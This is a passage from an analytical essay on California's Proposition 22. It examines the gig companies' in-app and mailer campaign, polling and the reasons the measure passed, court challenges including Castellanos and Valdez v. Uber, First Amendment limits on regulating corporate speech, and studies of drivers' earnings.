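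Leaflets like these, known as slate mailers, are one of the oldest forms of political advertising in California. A consultant usually designs the card to look like an organisation's recommendations and then sells places on it. KQED reports that public-relations firms working for the Yes campaign created the mailers. In Axios' *Gig companies face criticism over California campaign tactics*, a spokesman for the campaign says that it was one of half a dozen campaigns on the card, that all of them paid the vendor, and that it reported the expense. The payments were modest, which fits the spokesman's account better than KQED's. But his reply does not address Sanders's complaint. The campaign had paid for a place on a list whose title would lead a trusting voter to believe that progressives in Sanders's camp supported the measure.

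The California branch of the NAACP, the country's best-known Black civil-rights organisation, did endorse the measure, but the campaign also paid $85,000 to a consulting firm run by the branch's president, Alice Huffman. She wrote editorials for the measure and appeared in Uber's marketing. Her firm received $1.2 million in all that year, and she had a history of taking money from corporations to back their initiatives. The payment may not have decided the endorsement, since she may have agreed with the companies anyway. But voters could not treat the endorsement as independent advice, and anyone who saw only the NAACP's name on a leaflet would not have known about the payment.

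The endorsement fit the campaign's wider presentation of Proposition 22 as a matter of racial justice, since most of the drivers were people of colour. Lyft set a television advertisement to a recording of the poet Maya Angelou, and that summer Uber had put up billboards telling people who tolerated racism to delete the app. The state's Hispanic, Black and Asian American chambers of commerce backed the measure. Representative Barbara Lee, Mayor Michael Tubbs of Stockton and members of the legislature's Black and Latino caucuses opposed it. Tubbs argued that it would leave Black and brown drivers without sick pay, workers' compensation or unemployment insurance. Vetter answered that it would protect their jobs and independence and give them an earnings guarantee. Governor Newsom, who had signed AB 5, took no position.

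### The companies' defence and the older cases

The companies described their methods as ordinary persuasion by businesses with much to lose. Davis White, an Uber spokesman, said the app was helping drivers "share their voice with millions of riders". CJ Macklin of Lyft said the company was fighting so hard because hundreds of thousands of drivers could lose the chance to earn money on Lyft if the measure failed. When reporters asked about the bags and stickers, Vetter said each company was communicating with its customers in its own way "because of the high stakes in this election".

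Some political professionals agreed that Uber's notification was nothing new. Rob Stutzman, once Governor Schwarzenegger's deputy chief of staff for communications, told the Los Angeles Times that it had struck him as aggressive at first, but that he saw no technical difference between it and any other corporation's appeal to its customers to support a law. Schwarzenegger's signature drive at Costco in 2004 is an example, and it provoked a similar complaint. The Teamsters, who represented about 11,000 of Costco's Californian workers, asked the state attorney general to look into whether the company was forcing employees to engage in politics. In 2016, some pornography sites had gone further than Uber did by cutting off their Californian users altogether.

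Stutzman is right about the principle, but the older cases were much smaller or much shorter. Shoppers in Burbank could walk past the governor's table, and the pornography sites' protest, though impossible to miss, was over in a day. Uber kept its messages up for weeks in an app that people relied on to get around, could send new ones whenever it liked, and reworded the "confirm" button soon after riders complained. Mike Roth, a spokesman for the No campaign, noted that corporations normally try hard to keep politics away from their brands. Uber and Lyft had evidently decided that losing the vote would hurt them more than irritating their riders.

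David McCuan, a political scientist at Sonoma State University who studies ballot campaigns, called the use of a popular app "the ultimate direct marketing". He said people were watching how much money it takes to win a Yes vote and how much it helps to message users directly. He expected other businesses to regard the companies' method as "gold" if the campaign won.

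## Why Proposition 22 passed

Proposition 22 passed on November 3, 2020, by 9,957,858 votes to 7,027,467, or 58.6 percent to 41.4. Ballotpedia's certified count has a few hundred more votes on each side, but the percentages are the same. The companies won a Yes vote, which no platform company had done in the votes of 2015 and 2016. Whether others can repeat this depends on what produced the 17-point margin, and the in-app messages are only one possible cause.

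### The path of the polls

In mid-September 2020, 39 percent of likely California voters supported Proposition 22, 36 percent opposed it and 25 percent were undecided (DiCamillo, 2020, *Tabulations from a Mid-September 2020 Survey of California Likely Voters*). Eric Schickler, a co-director of the Berkeley institute that ran the poll, told KQED that a measure at 39 percent was probably "at least a slight underdog". Five weeks later, support had risen to 46 percent and opposition to 42 percent (DiCamillo, 2020, *Tabulations from a Late October 2020 Survey of California Likely Voters*).

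Several pollsters had Proposition 22 well ahead all along, although the Los Angeles Times describes its rise from 39 percent to 58.6 percent as a comeback. Axios' *The gig economy is on the ballot* (2020) cites a September SurveyUSA poll for the San Diego Union-Tribune and 10News that showed a 14-point lead. Redfield & Wilton and Ipsos found larger leads. The last column below leaves out undecided voters to make the polls easier to compare with the result.

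| Pollster | Dates (2020) | Yes | No | Undecided | Yes, among the decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redfield & Wilton | August 9 | 41% | 26% | 34% | 61% |
| Berkeley | September 9–15 | 39% | 36% | 25% | 52% |
| Redfield & Wilton | September 19–21 | 53% | 27% | 20% | 66% |
| SurveyUSA | September 26–28 | 45% | 31% | 25% | 59% |
| Ipsos | October 7–15 | 62% | 23% | 15% | 73% |
| Berkeley | October 16–21 | 46% | 42% | 12% | 52% |
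| Redfield & Wilton | October 27–30 | 62% | 28% | 9% | 69% |

Between the two Berkeley polls, Yes gained seven points and No gained six. The lead therefore changed by only one point, even though Uber's pop-up and most of the notifications appeared in those weeks. In Redfield & Wilton's polls, the lead more than doubled between August and the end of October, which suggests a much more effective campaign than the Berkeley polls do. SurveyUSA's late-September figure for decided voters nearly matched the final result.

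The polls may disagree partly because of their wording. Berkeley's tables include the official ballot title, which describes the measure as exempting companies from providing employee benefits. If Berkeley's respondents saw that title and other pollsters used a more favorable description, Berkeley would have found less support.

Late deciders alone can't explain why Proposition 22 did better than the Berkeley polls suggested. Mark DiCamillo, who ran those polls, told the Los Angeles Times that most late deciders voted Yes. If two-thirds of the undecided voters in his October poll had chosen Yes, the measure would have finished at 54 percent. Reaching the actual result would have taken all of them and a few No voters. Either opinion shifted a good deal in the last twelve days or the Berkeley polls had understated support from the start. The other polls make an understatement more likely.

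### Party and place

Some voters needed little persuasion. In DiCamillo's October poll, Republicans favoured the measure by 71 percent to 21 and Democrats opposed it by 52 to 34, although the Los Angeles Times reported no pronounced partisan divide. Votes on other measures followed the same pattern. Among Proposition 22's supporters, 61 percent opposed Proposition 15, which would have raised taxes on commercial property, and 65 percent opposed Proposition 21, which would have extended rent control. Most opponents of Proposition 22 supported both.

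California rejected those two measures on the same day, along with one on affirmative action and a union-backed one on dialysis clinics. The Dispatch's *California Voters Show an Independent Streak* presents several of these defeats as evidence that Californians' progressivism has a limit. Many people who voted Yes on 22 were probably voting against regulation of business in general, and would have done so even without a notification from Uber.

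This explanation accounts for far less than the 58.6 percent of the vote that Yes received. Joe Biden carried the state by almost 30 points, and Democrats made up nearly half of the likely voters in Berkeley's poll. By Uber's count, 47 percent of Democrats voted Yes, as did majorities in 35 congressional districts that Biden won. The 47 percent must be an estimate, since ballots are secret, but the measure could not have won so easily without many Democrats. If the campaign had an effect, it was most likely among them.

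The county results fit poorly with the idea that users of the apps carried the measure. Some of its best results were in Shasta and Glenn, rural counties far from the companies' main markets, where it won 70 percent of the vote. Five of the nine Bay Area counties voted No, including San Francisco, where Uber has its headquarters and 60 percent of voters opposed the measure. The political scientist Jason McDaniel told the Los Angeles Times that San Franciscans had treated the vote as a referendum on the companies, which many of them blamed for the city's problems.

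*From Affirmative Action to Gig Economy* (Lee, Chan and Masuoka, 2021) compares precincts with large Asian American, Latino, white and Black populations in nine counties. Support varied more by region than by race. In mostly white precincts of Alameda County, 40 percent voted Yes and 83 percent voted for Biden, while in mostly white precincts of Orange County, 71 percent voted Yes and 47 percent voted for Biden. Within Los Angeles County, support was between 54 and 59 percent in all four kinds of precinct.

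Lee and colleagues credit the advertising with evening out racial differences. They did not test this, and could not easily have done so, because the campaign advertised statewide and they had no comparison between places that saw more and fewer ads. A 15-point gap between white and Latino precincts also remained in Orange County. A study comparing precincts by how many people there used the apps would be more relevant, but nobody seems to have published one.

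### Fear of losing the service

DiCamillo argues that voters' habit of keeping things as they are, which usually leads them to vote No, helped the companies this time because a Yes vote did that. AB 5 had changed the law but not the service, and only a No vote might force the companies to reorganise. The California Secretary of State (2020) described a No vote similarly in the official guide, stating that companies would have to hire drivers as employees if the courts so decided.

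Capitol Weekly's *An early-voting survey of the ballot propositions* asked people who had already returned their ballots by post how they would characterise their vote on Proposition 22. Among Yes voters, 53 percent chose the option of ensuring that businesses such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash could continue, compared with 13 percent of No voters. This is the best evidence that the prospect of losing the service influenced voters, though people could have chosen that option because they believed the threat of a shutdown or simply because they liked the companies.

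The threat of a shutdown also became more credible very late in the campaign, when the appeals court upheld the order against Uber and Lyft on October 22. Berkeley had finished its last poll the day before, so neither of its surveys could show any effect of the ruling. But voters in Shasta and Glenn counties had the least to lose if ride-hailing stopped, so fear of a shutdown explains the measure's largest majorities less well than it explains the Yes votes of Democrats in Los Angeles.

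### The promise to drivers and the official wording

In the Capitol Weekly survey, 40 percent of Yes voters said they were ensuring that drivers could earn livable wages, and 78 percent of No voters gave the same reason. Paul Mitchell, who conducted the survey, told the Los Angeles Times that the Yes side had "co-opted the best message of the no side". Nicole Moore, who organised drivers against the measure, said people kept congratulating her on its passage.

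If 40 percent of all Yes voters had this motive, they numbered almost 4 million. The measure would have failed if 37 percent of them had voted No. So a misunderstanding about benefits could, in principle, have decided the result.

The early voters surveyed leaned heavily Democratic, and Democrats are probably more inclined to think of wages, so the share of Yes voters who cared about wages may have been lower in the whole electorate. The survey also allowed only two substantive answers. And Yes voters who cared about wages were not necessarily confused. Someone who believed the companies' forecast that most drivers would lose their jobs could reasonably think a guarantee for contractors was better than no job.

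Evidence that voters regretted passing Proposition 22 is weak. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *California App Drivers Seem Happy that Proposition 22 Passed* quotes a Washington Post report of Californians with "buyer's remorse" and treats it as anecdotal. The institute is an advocacy group that opposes regulation, but a newspaper's interviews can't show how common a feeling is. Protect App-Based Drivers and Services (2022), the companies' coalition, claimed that the measure had majority support after it passed, including from 59 percent of Democrats. The coalition is also an interested party, but if its figure is roughly right, few Democrats had turned against the measure. More would probably have done so if voters had widely misunderstood it.

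The official wording is unlikely to have misled voters in the companies' favour. Attorney General Becerra, who was suing Uber and Lyft at the time, titled the measure "Exempts App-Based Transportation and Delivery Companies from Providing Employee Benefits to Certain Drivers". The Yes campaign went to court to change the title and lost. Voters who read only the title would have learned what drivers stood to lose but not what they would gain.

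The longer summary was more balanced, since it listed minimum earnings and healthcare subsidies after the protections that contractors lack. The short description that Yolo County published with its results includes the phrase "other compensation", which might have reassured some voters. But the summary was hard to read. Ballotpedia used a standard readability formula to rate it at grade 18, well beyond an undergraduate degree. Voters who gave up on it could still rely on the advertisements, far more of which supported the measure than opposed it.

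### Drivers' support and the pandemic

Drivers' own votes made little difference. The campaign forecast that an employment model would eliminate up to 900,000 jobs, or as many as 90 percent of them, which implies about a million drivers. Stride Health's *How Gig Economy Workers Plan To Vote on Prop 22*, publicised by Protect Drivers and Services, is the most useful survey for estimating how they voted. It surveyed over 1,300 gig workers who used Stride's services, 82 percent of whom were registered to vote, and found that 62 percent of drivers planned to vote Yes and 14 percent No. If every registered driver in the state had voted and split in those proportions, drivers would have contributed just under 400,000 votes to the margin of 2.93 million.

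Drivers' support could have mattered much more by persuading other voters. Those who wanted to do right by drivers had a reason to ask what drivers wanted, and the campaign cited the 72 percent figure. That figure came from interviews with 718 drivers in May and June 2020, according to Americans for Tax Reform, an advocacy group that promoted the survey. The No side also had evidence, from UC Santa Cruz researchers who found that gig workers in San Francisco valued fair pay and employment protections as much as flexibility. The findings are compatible, but "drivers support this" is much easier to convey on a phone screen.

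Lane Kasselman, once Uber's head of communications, saw a class divide in the Los Angeles returns. He thought people who had done gig work, or might, voted to keep it free of an employer's restrictions, while richer people who only used the services voted for rights they would never need themselves. The measure won in Compton, Inglewood and East Los Angeles and lost in Santa Monica and Los Feliz, which fits his account. But it also won in Beverly Hills, and DiCamillo's statewide figures show the opposite pattern, with voters in households earning under $20,000 narrowly opposing the measure and those in households earning over $200,000 narrowly supporting it.

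The pandemic could have helped either side. Unemployment made a warning about lost jobs more alarming, and many restaurants relied on deliveries. Protect App-Based Drivers and Services puts merchants' revenue through the apps at $9.1 billion for 2020. But the pandemic also exposed drivers who had no sick pay or unemployment insurance, which was the best argument for a No vote. Its effect on the result is unknown. Berkeley's October poll included a question about the pandemic and school funding under Proposition 15, but none about the pandemic and Proposition 22.

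### Whether money decides ballot measures

The companies' side raised almost 11 times as much as the unions, but political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether money can get a ballot measure passed.

The older view was that spending mostly can't get a ballot measure passed. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999) compared measures in several American states by who funded each side, and found that businesses and other economic interests were good at defeating measures but poor at passing them. This is consistent with voters' tendency to vote No by default.

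Such comparisons can make spending look useless even when advertisements win votes. Proponents spend most when they expect a close vote or a defeat, so expensive Yes campaigns tend to be for unpopular measures.

Two later studies tried to avoid this problem. Thomas Stratmann's *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (2006) compared votes on the same measure across parts of California where campaigns bought different amounts of television advertising. It found that advertising on either side had a sizeable effect, and that advertising for a measure worked at least as well as advertising against it. De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser's *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011) studied California initiatives from 1976 to 2004 using statistical instruments, which are factors that affect how much a side spends without otherwise affecting the vote. It also found strong effects on both sides,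 and early polls on some of the measures supported the same conclusion.

An experiment is the cleanest way to measure whether a campaign changes votes. *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (Rogers and Middleton, 2015) reports one run in Oregon in 2008 with a political committee that was mailing voting recommendations. Rogers and Middleton randomly chose which precincts would receive the mail, in a study involving about 18 percent of the state's households, and compared the official returns. The mail moved votes towards Yes on some measures and No on others, but hardly affected turnout. They estimate that two initiatives would have passed without the campaign against them. These effects came from leaflets alone, a much weaker form of campaigning than the $205 million campaign for Proposition 22.

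Gerber's finding that spending rarely gets a ballot measure passed therefore looks too strong, at least as a claim about cause, because spending on the Yes side does win votes. It is unclear how many votes it won in 2020, because these studies cover much smaller campaigns, and the thousandth advertisement a voter sees presumably has less effect than the tenth.

A campaign can lose despite an enormous spending advantage. In June 2010 the utility PG&E put Proposition 16 on the ballot, which would have required local governments to get approval from two-thirds of local voters before setting up or expanding a public electricity service. PG&E spent $46 million and its opponents spent roughly $100,000, but the measure lost by about five points, and most of the counties that PG&E served voted No. In 2022 a sports-betting initiative with a nine-figure budget lost by an even wider margin.

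PG&E outspent its opponents by a far greater ratio than Uber and its allies did, yet PG&E's measure failed and Proposition 22 passed, so the ratio alone cannot explain the results. A better explanation is that Uber and Lyft could use their money to repeat a warning that people might be left without a ride if Proposition 22 failed, which a court order had by then given some support. PG&E had no such warning, because rejecting its measure left everyone's electricity as it was.

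### How much the app could have done

Proposition 22 passed by 2,930,391 votes. About 1.47 million people, half the margin, would have had to switch from Yes to No to reverse the result, since each switch narrows the margin by two votes. That is 8.6 percent of all valid votes, or nearly 15 percent of the Yes vote.

The companies' in-app messages probably did not win the vote on their own. If the messages had reached half of all voters, they would have had to move about 17 percent of those people from No to Yes, including late deciders who would otherwise have chosen No. They probably reached fewer than half. Uber's riders and food-delivery customers together made up at most 14 percent of voters, and Uber would have had to convert about three in five of them to produce the victory alone. The other companies had customers too, but many were the same people. Effects this large would be extraordinary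 for any form of political advertising, especially a screen that most people tap to close.

DiCamillo's polls also show no sign of such an effect. Support grew most among older adults, whereas one would expect the effect to be largest among younger adults, who use ride-hailing much more.

| Age | September, Yes–No | October, Yes–No |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 36–40 | 36–55 |
| 30–39 | 33–42 | 36–52 |
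| 40–49 | 36–37 | 44–43 |
| 50–64 | 43–34 | 52–37 |
| 65–74 | 42–34 | 48–38 |
| 75 and over | 41–32 | 61–30 |

The Yes share among people under 30 did not rise during five weeks of notifications and pop-ups. Television, or Republicans and Democrats adopting their parties' positions, seems a better explanation for this pattern than the messages. The evidence is only suggestive, because the oldest group had about 520 respondents in each poll, the two polls sampled different people, and young voters might have turned against the measure even more sharply without the messages.

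The app almost certainly did not win the vote by itself, but it may well have contributed. If its messages reached half the voters and changed the minds of 3 percent of those, they moved about 250,000 people, or 1.5 percent of all voters. That would raise a measure from 49 percent to 50.5 for very little money. It is much easier to believe that advertising, the shutdown threat, the mailers and the app together changed the 8.6 percent of votes needed. Some of the app's influence may also have been indirect, through riders who repeated what they had read to people who never used Uber.

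Nobody can separate these influences after the fact, because the companies sent the same warnings by phone, post and television to much the same people in the same weeks. A San Diego Democrat who voted Yes for fear of a shutdown might have come across the idea in a pop-up, a commercial or a news report about the court order. As far as anyone outside the company knows, Uber also didn't withhold its messages from any group of Californian riders, so there is no comparison group.

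Uber could have measured the effect of its in-app messages with a randomised test. Before the campaign, it would have divided its Californian accounts at random into four groups: one with no political messages, one with the warning about prices and lost service, one with the promise to drivers, and one with both. All four groups would have seen the same television and news, so any difference in their votes would have come from the app's messages, and comparing the groups would have shown whether the threat or the promise had worked. To measure the effect of television as well, the campaign could have varied how much it advertised from one media market to another, though California has too few markets for a precise answer.

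Because the ballot is secret, researchers would have to survey the groups afterwards, or randomly assign precincts and compare the official returns, as Rogers and Middleton did. A company with over a million riders in the state could do either. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a one-point effect takes about 39,000 survey responses in each group, while detecting a 17-point effect takes about 140.

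Facebook ran a test of this sort on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond and colleagues, 2012) reports that a message showing users which of their friends had voted raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points compared with no message. The test measured turnout rather than persuasion, and it covered one message on one day rather than a campaign of several weeks. Still, it is one of the few public measurements of the effect of a political message inside a popular app. App companies routinely compare versions of their screens on random groups of users. Uber may have done so with its Proposition 22 pop-up, in which case it knows better than any outsider how many votes the pop-up won.

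## What courts and regulators allowed, and what drivers received, after the vote

Twelve days before the 2020 election, two drivers and two advocacy groups sued Uber over its campaign in the driver app. One of the drivers, Hector Castellanos, had complained to KQED about the Proposition 22 box in the app. The later case that decided whether Proposition 22 was valid is named after him.

### The drivers' suit against Uber

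Since at least 1915, California has barred employers from putting political pressure on their employees. Section 1101 of the labour code forbids employers to control or direct employees' political activities, and section 1102 forbids them to influence those activities by threatening employees' jobs. In *Valdez v. Uber*, drivers accused the company of both. They said Uber had pressed them to vote Yes, answer surveys about their voting and send in videos supporting the measure, while warning that it might cut its Californian workforce by 70 percent if the measure failed. That warning would give drivers who hoped to keep their work a reason to show Uber their support.

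Uber tried to move the drivers' case over its in-app ads to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back because the company had not shown that enough money was at stake, according to Law360's *Uber Drivers Lose Push For App Ad Ban In Calif. Prop Fight*. On October 28, 2020, six days before the vote, Judge Richard Ulmer of the San Francisco Superior Court refused to order Uber to stop the ads.

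Two of the judge's reasons were specific to this case. The drivers had not explained why they waited until late October to sue over a driver campaign that Uber had begun in August, and they could not point to anyone Uber had punished for opposing the measure. Castellanos himself had pressed "OK" instead of "Yes on Prop 22", which the judge cited as a sign that the messages had done little to change drivers' behaviour.

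His other reasons came from the First Amendment and would have applied to a better-timed suit too. An order forbidding political messages before anyone sends them is a "prior restraint", the kind of limit on speech that American courts tolerate least. The drivers argued that Uber's claims were false and misleading, but Ulmer replied that falsity does not justify suppressing a statement on a public issue in advance. They had also asked him to make Uber tell drivers that they could vote No or not vote at all. He thought forcing a company to send a political message needed even stronger grounds than silencing it.

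Ulmer assumed for the sake of argument that the drivers were employees, and still thought they were unlikely to win. He did not rely on the companies' argument that the labour code does not protect contractors.

One trial judge made this ruling in a hurry, and it binds no other court. The objection to prior restraint also does not apply to penalties imposed later, which the drivers planned to seek. But the case does not appear to have produced a published decision on whether Uber broke the law, so that question is still open. Jessica Levinson, a law professor at Loyola, told CalMatters that going to court late in a campaign can vindicate people's rights and show the public how serious a complaint is. The measure's opponents also used other authorities this way, for instance by complaining to the Postmaster General that the Yes campaign had abused a postage discount meant for nonprofits.

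In 2024 the legislature passed SB 399, which bars employers from punishing employees who decline to listen to the employer's political views. A federal judge suspended it in September 2025, after business groups argued that it violated the First Amendment and conflicted with federal labour law. SB 399 protects employees, so it would probably have done little for Uber's drivers.

### What the state requires a company to disclose

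California regulates messages like Uber's mainly by requiring sponsors to identify themselves. A company that gives $10,000 or more to campaigns in a year counts as a committee under the state's Political Reform Act and must report its contributions, including non-cash ones. Advertisements about a ballot measure must state who paid for them. If the payer is a committee formed to support or oppose the measure, the advertisement must also name the committee's three largest contributors of $50,000 or more. The rules make allowances for electronic formats too small for the full notice, which matters for a push notification of a dozen words.

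None of this limits how often a company may send a message or requires the message to be fair. A larger label would have resolved the complaint about Uber's small grey "paid for by Uber".

Drivers fit awkwardly into these rules. California does not treat a company's spending on messages to its own employees as a campaign contribution, but the labour code limits how the company may use those messages. If drivers are contractors, Uber has to report its messages to them, and the labour code does not protect the drivers.

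### Why the First Amendment probably protects the pop-up

Freedman argues that a state could do little more than this even if it wanted to. He relies on two Supreme Court decisions, one protecting corporate political speech on any topic and the other protecting it even during a commercial transaction.

In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending money on ballot questions that did not materially affect their business. The banks and companies that challenged it wanted to oppose a graduated income tax. Massachusetts defended the law as a guard against corporations' undue influence. The Court reasoned that speech on a public question is equally valuable to voters whether it comes from a corporation or an individual. Justice White answered in dissent that states create corporations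 to pursue economic goals and give them limited liability and perpetual life for that purpose, so their speech is not an exercise of any individual's freedom.

The majority in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) noted that Massachusetts had no evidence of corporations overwhelming its referendums, and said such evidence would merit consideration. A state might now cite a $205 million campaign as evidence, but *Citizens United* (2010) leaves little room for that argument, because the Court rejected the idea that a legislature may limit corporate speech on the grounds that corporate wealth distorts elections. Even the Massachusetts law struck down in *Bellotti* would have permitted Uber's campaign, because it let corporations spend on measures that materially affected their business, and Proposition 22 plainly affected Uber's.

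*Consolidated Edison v. Public Service Commission* (1980) involved something closer to what riders saw on their phones. Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, sent customers a leaflet with their monthly bills, claiming that the benefits of nuclear power far outweighed any risk. The state commission then banned utilities from discussing controversial public issues in their bills. It argued mainly that customers were a captive audience, since they had to open the envelope to pay. The Court struck down the ban, observing that a customer who disliked the leaflet could throw it away.

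Freedman compares the customer opening a bill to the rider opening an app, and the comparison holds up well. Riders had to tap a button before they could order a car, but that takes no more effort than throwing away a leaflet. Consolidated Edison was also a monopoly, so its customers had less choice than Uber's, although riders who switched to Lyft in protest would have found it campaigning for the same measure. The captive-audience argument is stronger for drivers, whose income depended on the app, but Judge Ulmer was not persuaded by it in their case either.

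A state might instead try to treat the pop-up as advertising for Uber's service, since it warned of higher prices and longer waits. The Court held in another case, decided the same day as *Consolidated Edison*, that commercial speech has weaker protection. But the nuclear leaflet in *Consolidated Edison* also promoted something its publisher sold, and the Court still treated it as political speech.

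A state also could not easily make a company carry the other side's message. In the 1980s, California's utilities commission ordered PG&E to put a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes, but the Supreme Court overturned the order in 1986. A rule requiring Uber to show the No campaign's reply in its app would face the same objection.

Rules that apply whether or not a message is political have better prospects. A state could require every app to let users close any pop-up immediately, or to let them refuse promotional notifications without losing notices about their ride. Such a rule would be harder to attack as censorship because it would apply equally to a message about Proposition 22 and a discount offer. It would make the campaign less intrusive, but just as many people would see it at least once.

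### Freedman's two remedies

Instead of proposing rules of this kind, Freedman favors removing First Amendment protection from business corporations altogether and letting legislatures decide how far those companies may speak. He anticipates the objection that states would compete for companies by offering generous speech rights, and replies that corporations already have unlimited ones. Groups that people form to speak together, such as the NAACP, would keep their protection.

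Businesses and advocacy groups are harder to separate than this suggests. Most newspapers belong to profit-making corporations, so a legislature could restrict their editorials for and against Proposition 22 unless the courts exempted the press. Executives could also still spend their own money. The larger obstacle is that the Supreme Court would have to abandon about half a century of its own decisions, which Freedman concedes is unlikely with its present majority.

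In 2025, campaigners in Montana proposed a way around this. The state would stop granting corporations the power to spend money on politics, based on the same idea that a corporation has only the powers its creator gives it. Uber is a Delaware corporation, so a similar law in California would have to bind companies chartered elsewhere, and Uber would certainly argue that the law still restricted speech.

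The second remedy is a ban on misleading corporate campaigns. Freedman acknowledges that "misleading" is hard to define, that the deception often becomes clear only after the vote, and that honest companies could still turn their wealth into political power.

His own examples show the difficulty. The campaign told voters that drivers would earn at least $15.60 an hour, 120 percent of the $13 minimum wage. This was accurate for engaged time, which excludes waiting between rides, but badly misleading about a working day. To stop the claim, a judge would have had to rule in October on how to count waiting time, while economists were still arguing about it. He also writes that the companies lied about needing the measure to keep prices down, because they raised prices within months of winning. But the increases don't prove that they lied, since prices might have risen further if the companies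 had had to employ their drivers.

Courts have been hostile even to bans on outright lies. Minnesota made it a crime to knowingly spread false statements about a ballot measure, but a federal appeals court struck down the law in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014). A ban on merely misleading messages would be harder to defend.

If anything, the companies' legal position has improved since Freedman wrote. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which users' posts to show as protected expression. A company has an easier claim to that protection when it shows its own political message in its own app.

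### Castellanos and the survival of Proposition 22

Opponents had more success, for a while, challenging the measure itself. In January 2021, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and several drivers, including Castellanos, went directly to the California Supreme Court. The court declined to hear the case and told them to start in a lower court, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer.

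On August 20, 2021, Judge Frank Roesch of Alameda County ruled all of Proposition 22 unenforceable. His most serious objection concerned workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work regardless of fault. California's constitution gives the legislature complete, or "plenary," power to create that system. Section 7451 of the measure excluded drivers from it by making them contractors. Roesch reasoned that this took away a power only the legislature could exercise. The whole measure fell because the companies had written it to be void if a court struck down any part of section 7451.

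The exclusion could cost a driver's family hundreds of thousands of dollars. Freedman describes Khaled Zayyid, an Uber driver who died in September 2020 after catching Covid-19 while driving 80 hours a week. His family applied for death benefits estimated to be worth at least $320,000 but did not get them, because Uber had classed him as a contractor. He died before the vote, when drivers' status under AB 5 was still in dispute. Proposition 22 settled that dispute against families in the same position, though the accident insurance it requires covers some injuries.

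Roesch also found that the measure broke the rule limiting an initiative to a single subject, and he objected to the clause that treated any union bill as an amendment, which required a seven-eighths vote. The companies appealed, and the law stayed in force.

In March 2023 an appeals court reversed most of his ruling, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. It held that voters could legislate on workers' compensation and that the measure dealt with one subject. But it agreed that the companies had gone too far in defining what counts as an amendment, because Proposition 22 set up no system for drivers to bargain collectively and because courts decide whether a new law amends an old one. The judges struck that part and left the rest in force.

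In July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in *Castellanos v. State of California*, considering only the workers' compensation question. The court reasoned that although the legislature has broad power over workers' compensation, voters share the power to make laws and can use it on the same subject. The court did not decide whether the legislature could still extend workers' compensation to drivers, preferring to wait until it had such a law to review.

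The seven-eighths rule therefore still applies to the measure's own terms. To make companies pay drivers for waiting time, for example, the legislature would need 70 votes in the Assembly alone. A bill can fall short of that number even with little opposition. In 2026 the Assembly passed AB 2682, a technical correction to the drivers' union law, by 69 votes to 7, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Transportation network company drivers* (2026). The bill did not need a seven-eighths vote, and the committee had received no letters opposing it.

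### What drivers earned

Drivers stayed contractors throughout the litigation, so their earnings since the vote can be compared with what the campaign promised. Estimates of hourly earnings for 2021 and early 2022 range from about $6 to more than $34.

The highest estimate is from UC Riverside's Center for Economic Forecasting and Development. The app companies paid for the study and supplied a year of their records, covering everyone who had completed at least one ride or delivery. The lowest estimate is from the research institute PolicyLink and Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' group that had opposed the measure. It used trips that volunteers recorded with a tracking app. UC Berkeley's Labor Center published a third study in 2024, using records of about 52,000 trips in five American metropolitan areas from Gridwise, an app drivers use to track their earnings. Uber and Lyft had disputed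 the center's low estimate of the guarantee in 2020.

| Study | Sample | Hourly figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Riverside (2022) | 1.37 million drivers, October 2020 to September 2021 | $34.46 | Engaged time only, with tips, before car costs |
| Rideshare Drivers United and PolicyLink (2022) | 21 drivers, 3,020 trips, November and December 2021 | $6.20 | After car costs and the value of missing employee benefits |
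| UC Berkeley (2024) | About 1,100 drivers, January 2022 | About $7 before tips for Californian ride-hailing drivers | All working time, after car costs |

The studies differ much less on what the apps paid than on what to subtract from it. Rideshare Drivers United's volunteers grossed $26.30 an hour. The Riverside figure of $34.46 an hour leaves out waiting, which takes up roughly 30 percent of drivers' time by the estimate CalMatters gave before the vote. If the drivers in the companies' records waited that much, the Riverside figure comes to about $24 for each hour logged in, slightly below the volunteers' gross.

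Car costs account for much of the rest. If a driver covers 20 miles in an hour, including the miles between jobs, that costs $11.40 at 57 cents a mile, roughly the rate the IRS allowed for business driving. This leaves a little under $13, which is within the range the Legislative Analyst's Office gave voters in 2020. It estimated that most drivers probably made between $11 and $16 an hour after waiting time and expenses. A driver who would own a cheap car anyway and counts only the petrol would put the figure several dollars higher.

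The $6.20 figure is even lower because it also subtracts the value of benefits that an employee would have received. This is a reasonable way to compare contracting with employment, but it understates the money drivers took home. The sample of 21 volunteers is also too small to represent a workforce of hundreds of thousands. The Riverside study has a very large sample, but its figure overstates what drivers have to live on because it leaves out waiting time and vehicle expenses.

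Averages also don't show the difference between occasional and full-time drivers. The 1.37 million drivers in the companies' records earned $4.3 billion, or about $3,100 each over the year. At $34.46 an hour, that is around 90 engaged hours, or fewer than two a week. Most drivers therefore drove very little, as the Yes campaign had claimed. The small share of drivers who worked 40 hours a week did a much larger share of the driving.

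The Berkeley study seems the best guide to a regular ride-hailing driver's pay, because its sample was far larger than the volunteers' and it counted time and costs the companies left out. Its figure was just under half the $15 minimum wage California set for larger employers in 2022. A voter who read of "guaranteed earnings" at 120 percent of the minimum would have expected far more. However, drivers who chose to use an earnings tracker may not be typical, and January is a slow month.

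None of these studies measures what Proposition 22 changed, because Uber and Lyft treated drivers as contractors both before and after it. The main change in pay was the earnings floor, which in 2022 was $18 per engaged hour plus mileage. It may rarely have applied, since average earnings in the companies' study were well above that. For a driver engaged 70 percent of the time, the floor came to $12.60 per logged-in hour before mileage, or 84 percent of the minimum wage.

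### The stipend, fares and enforcement

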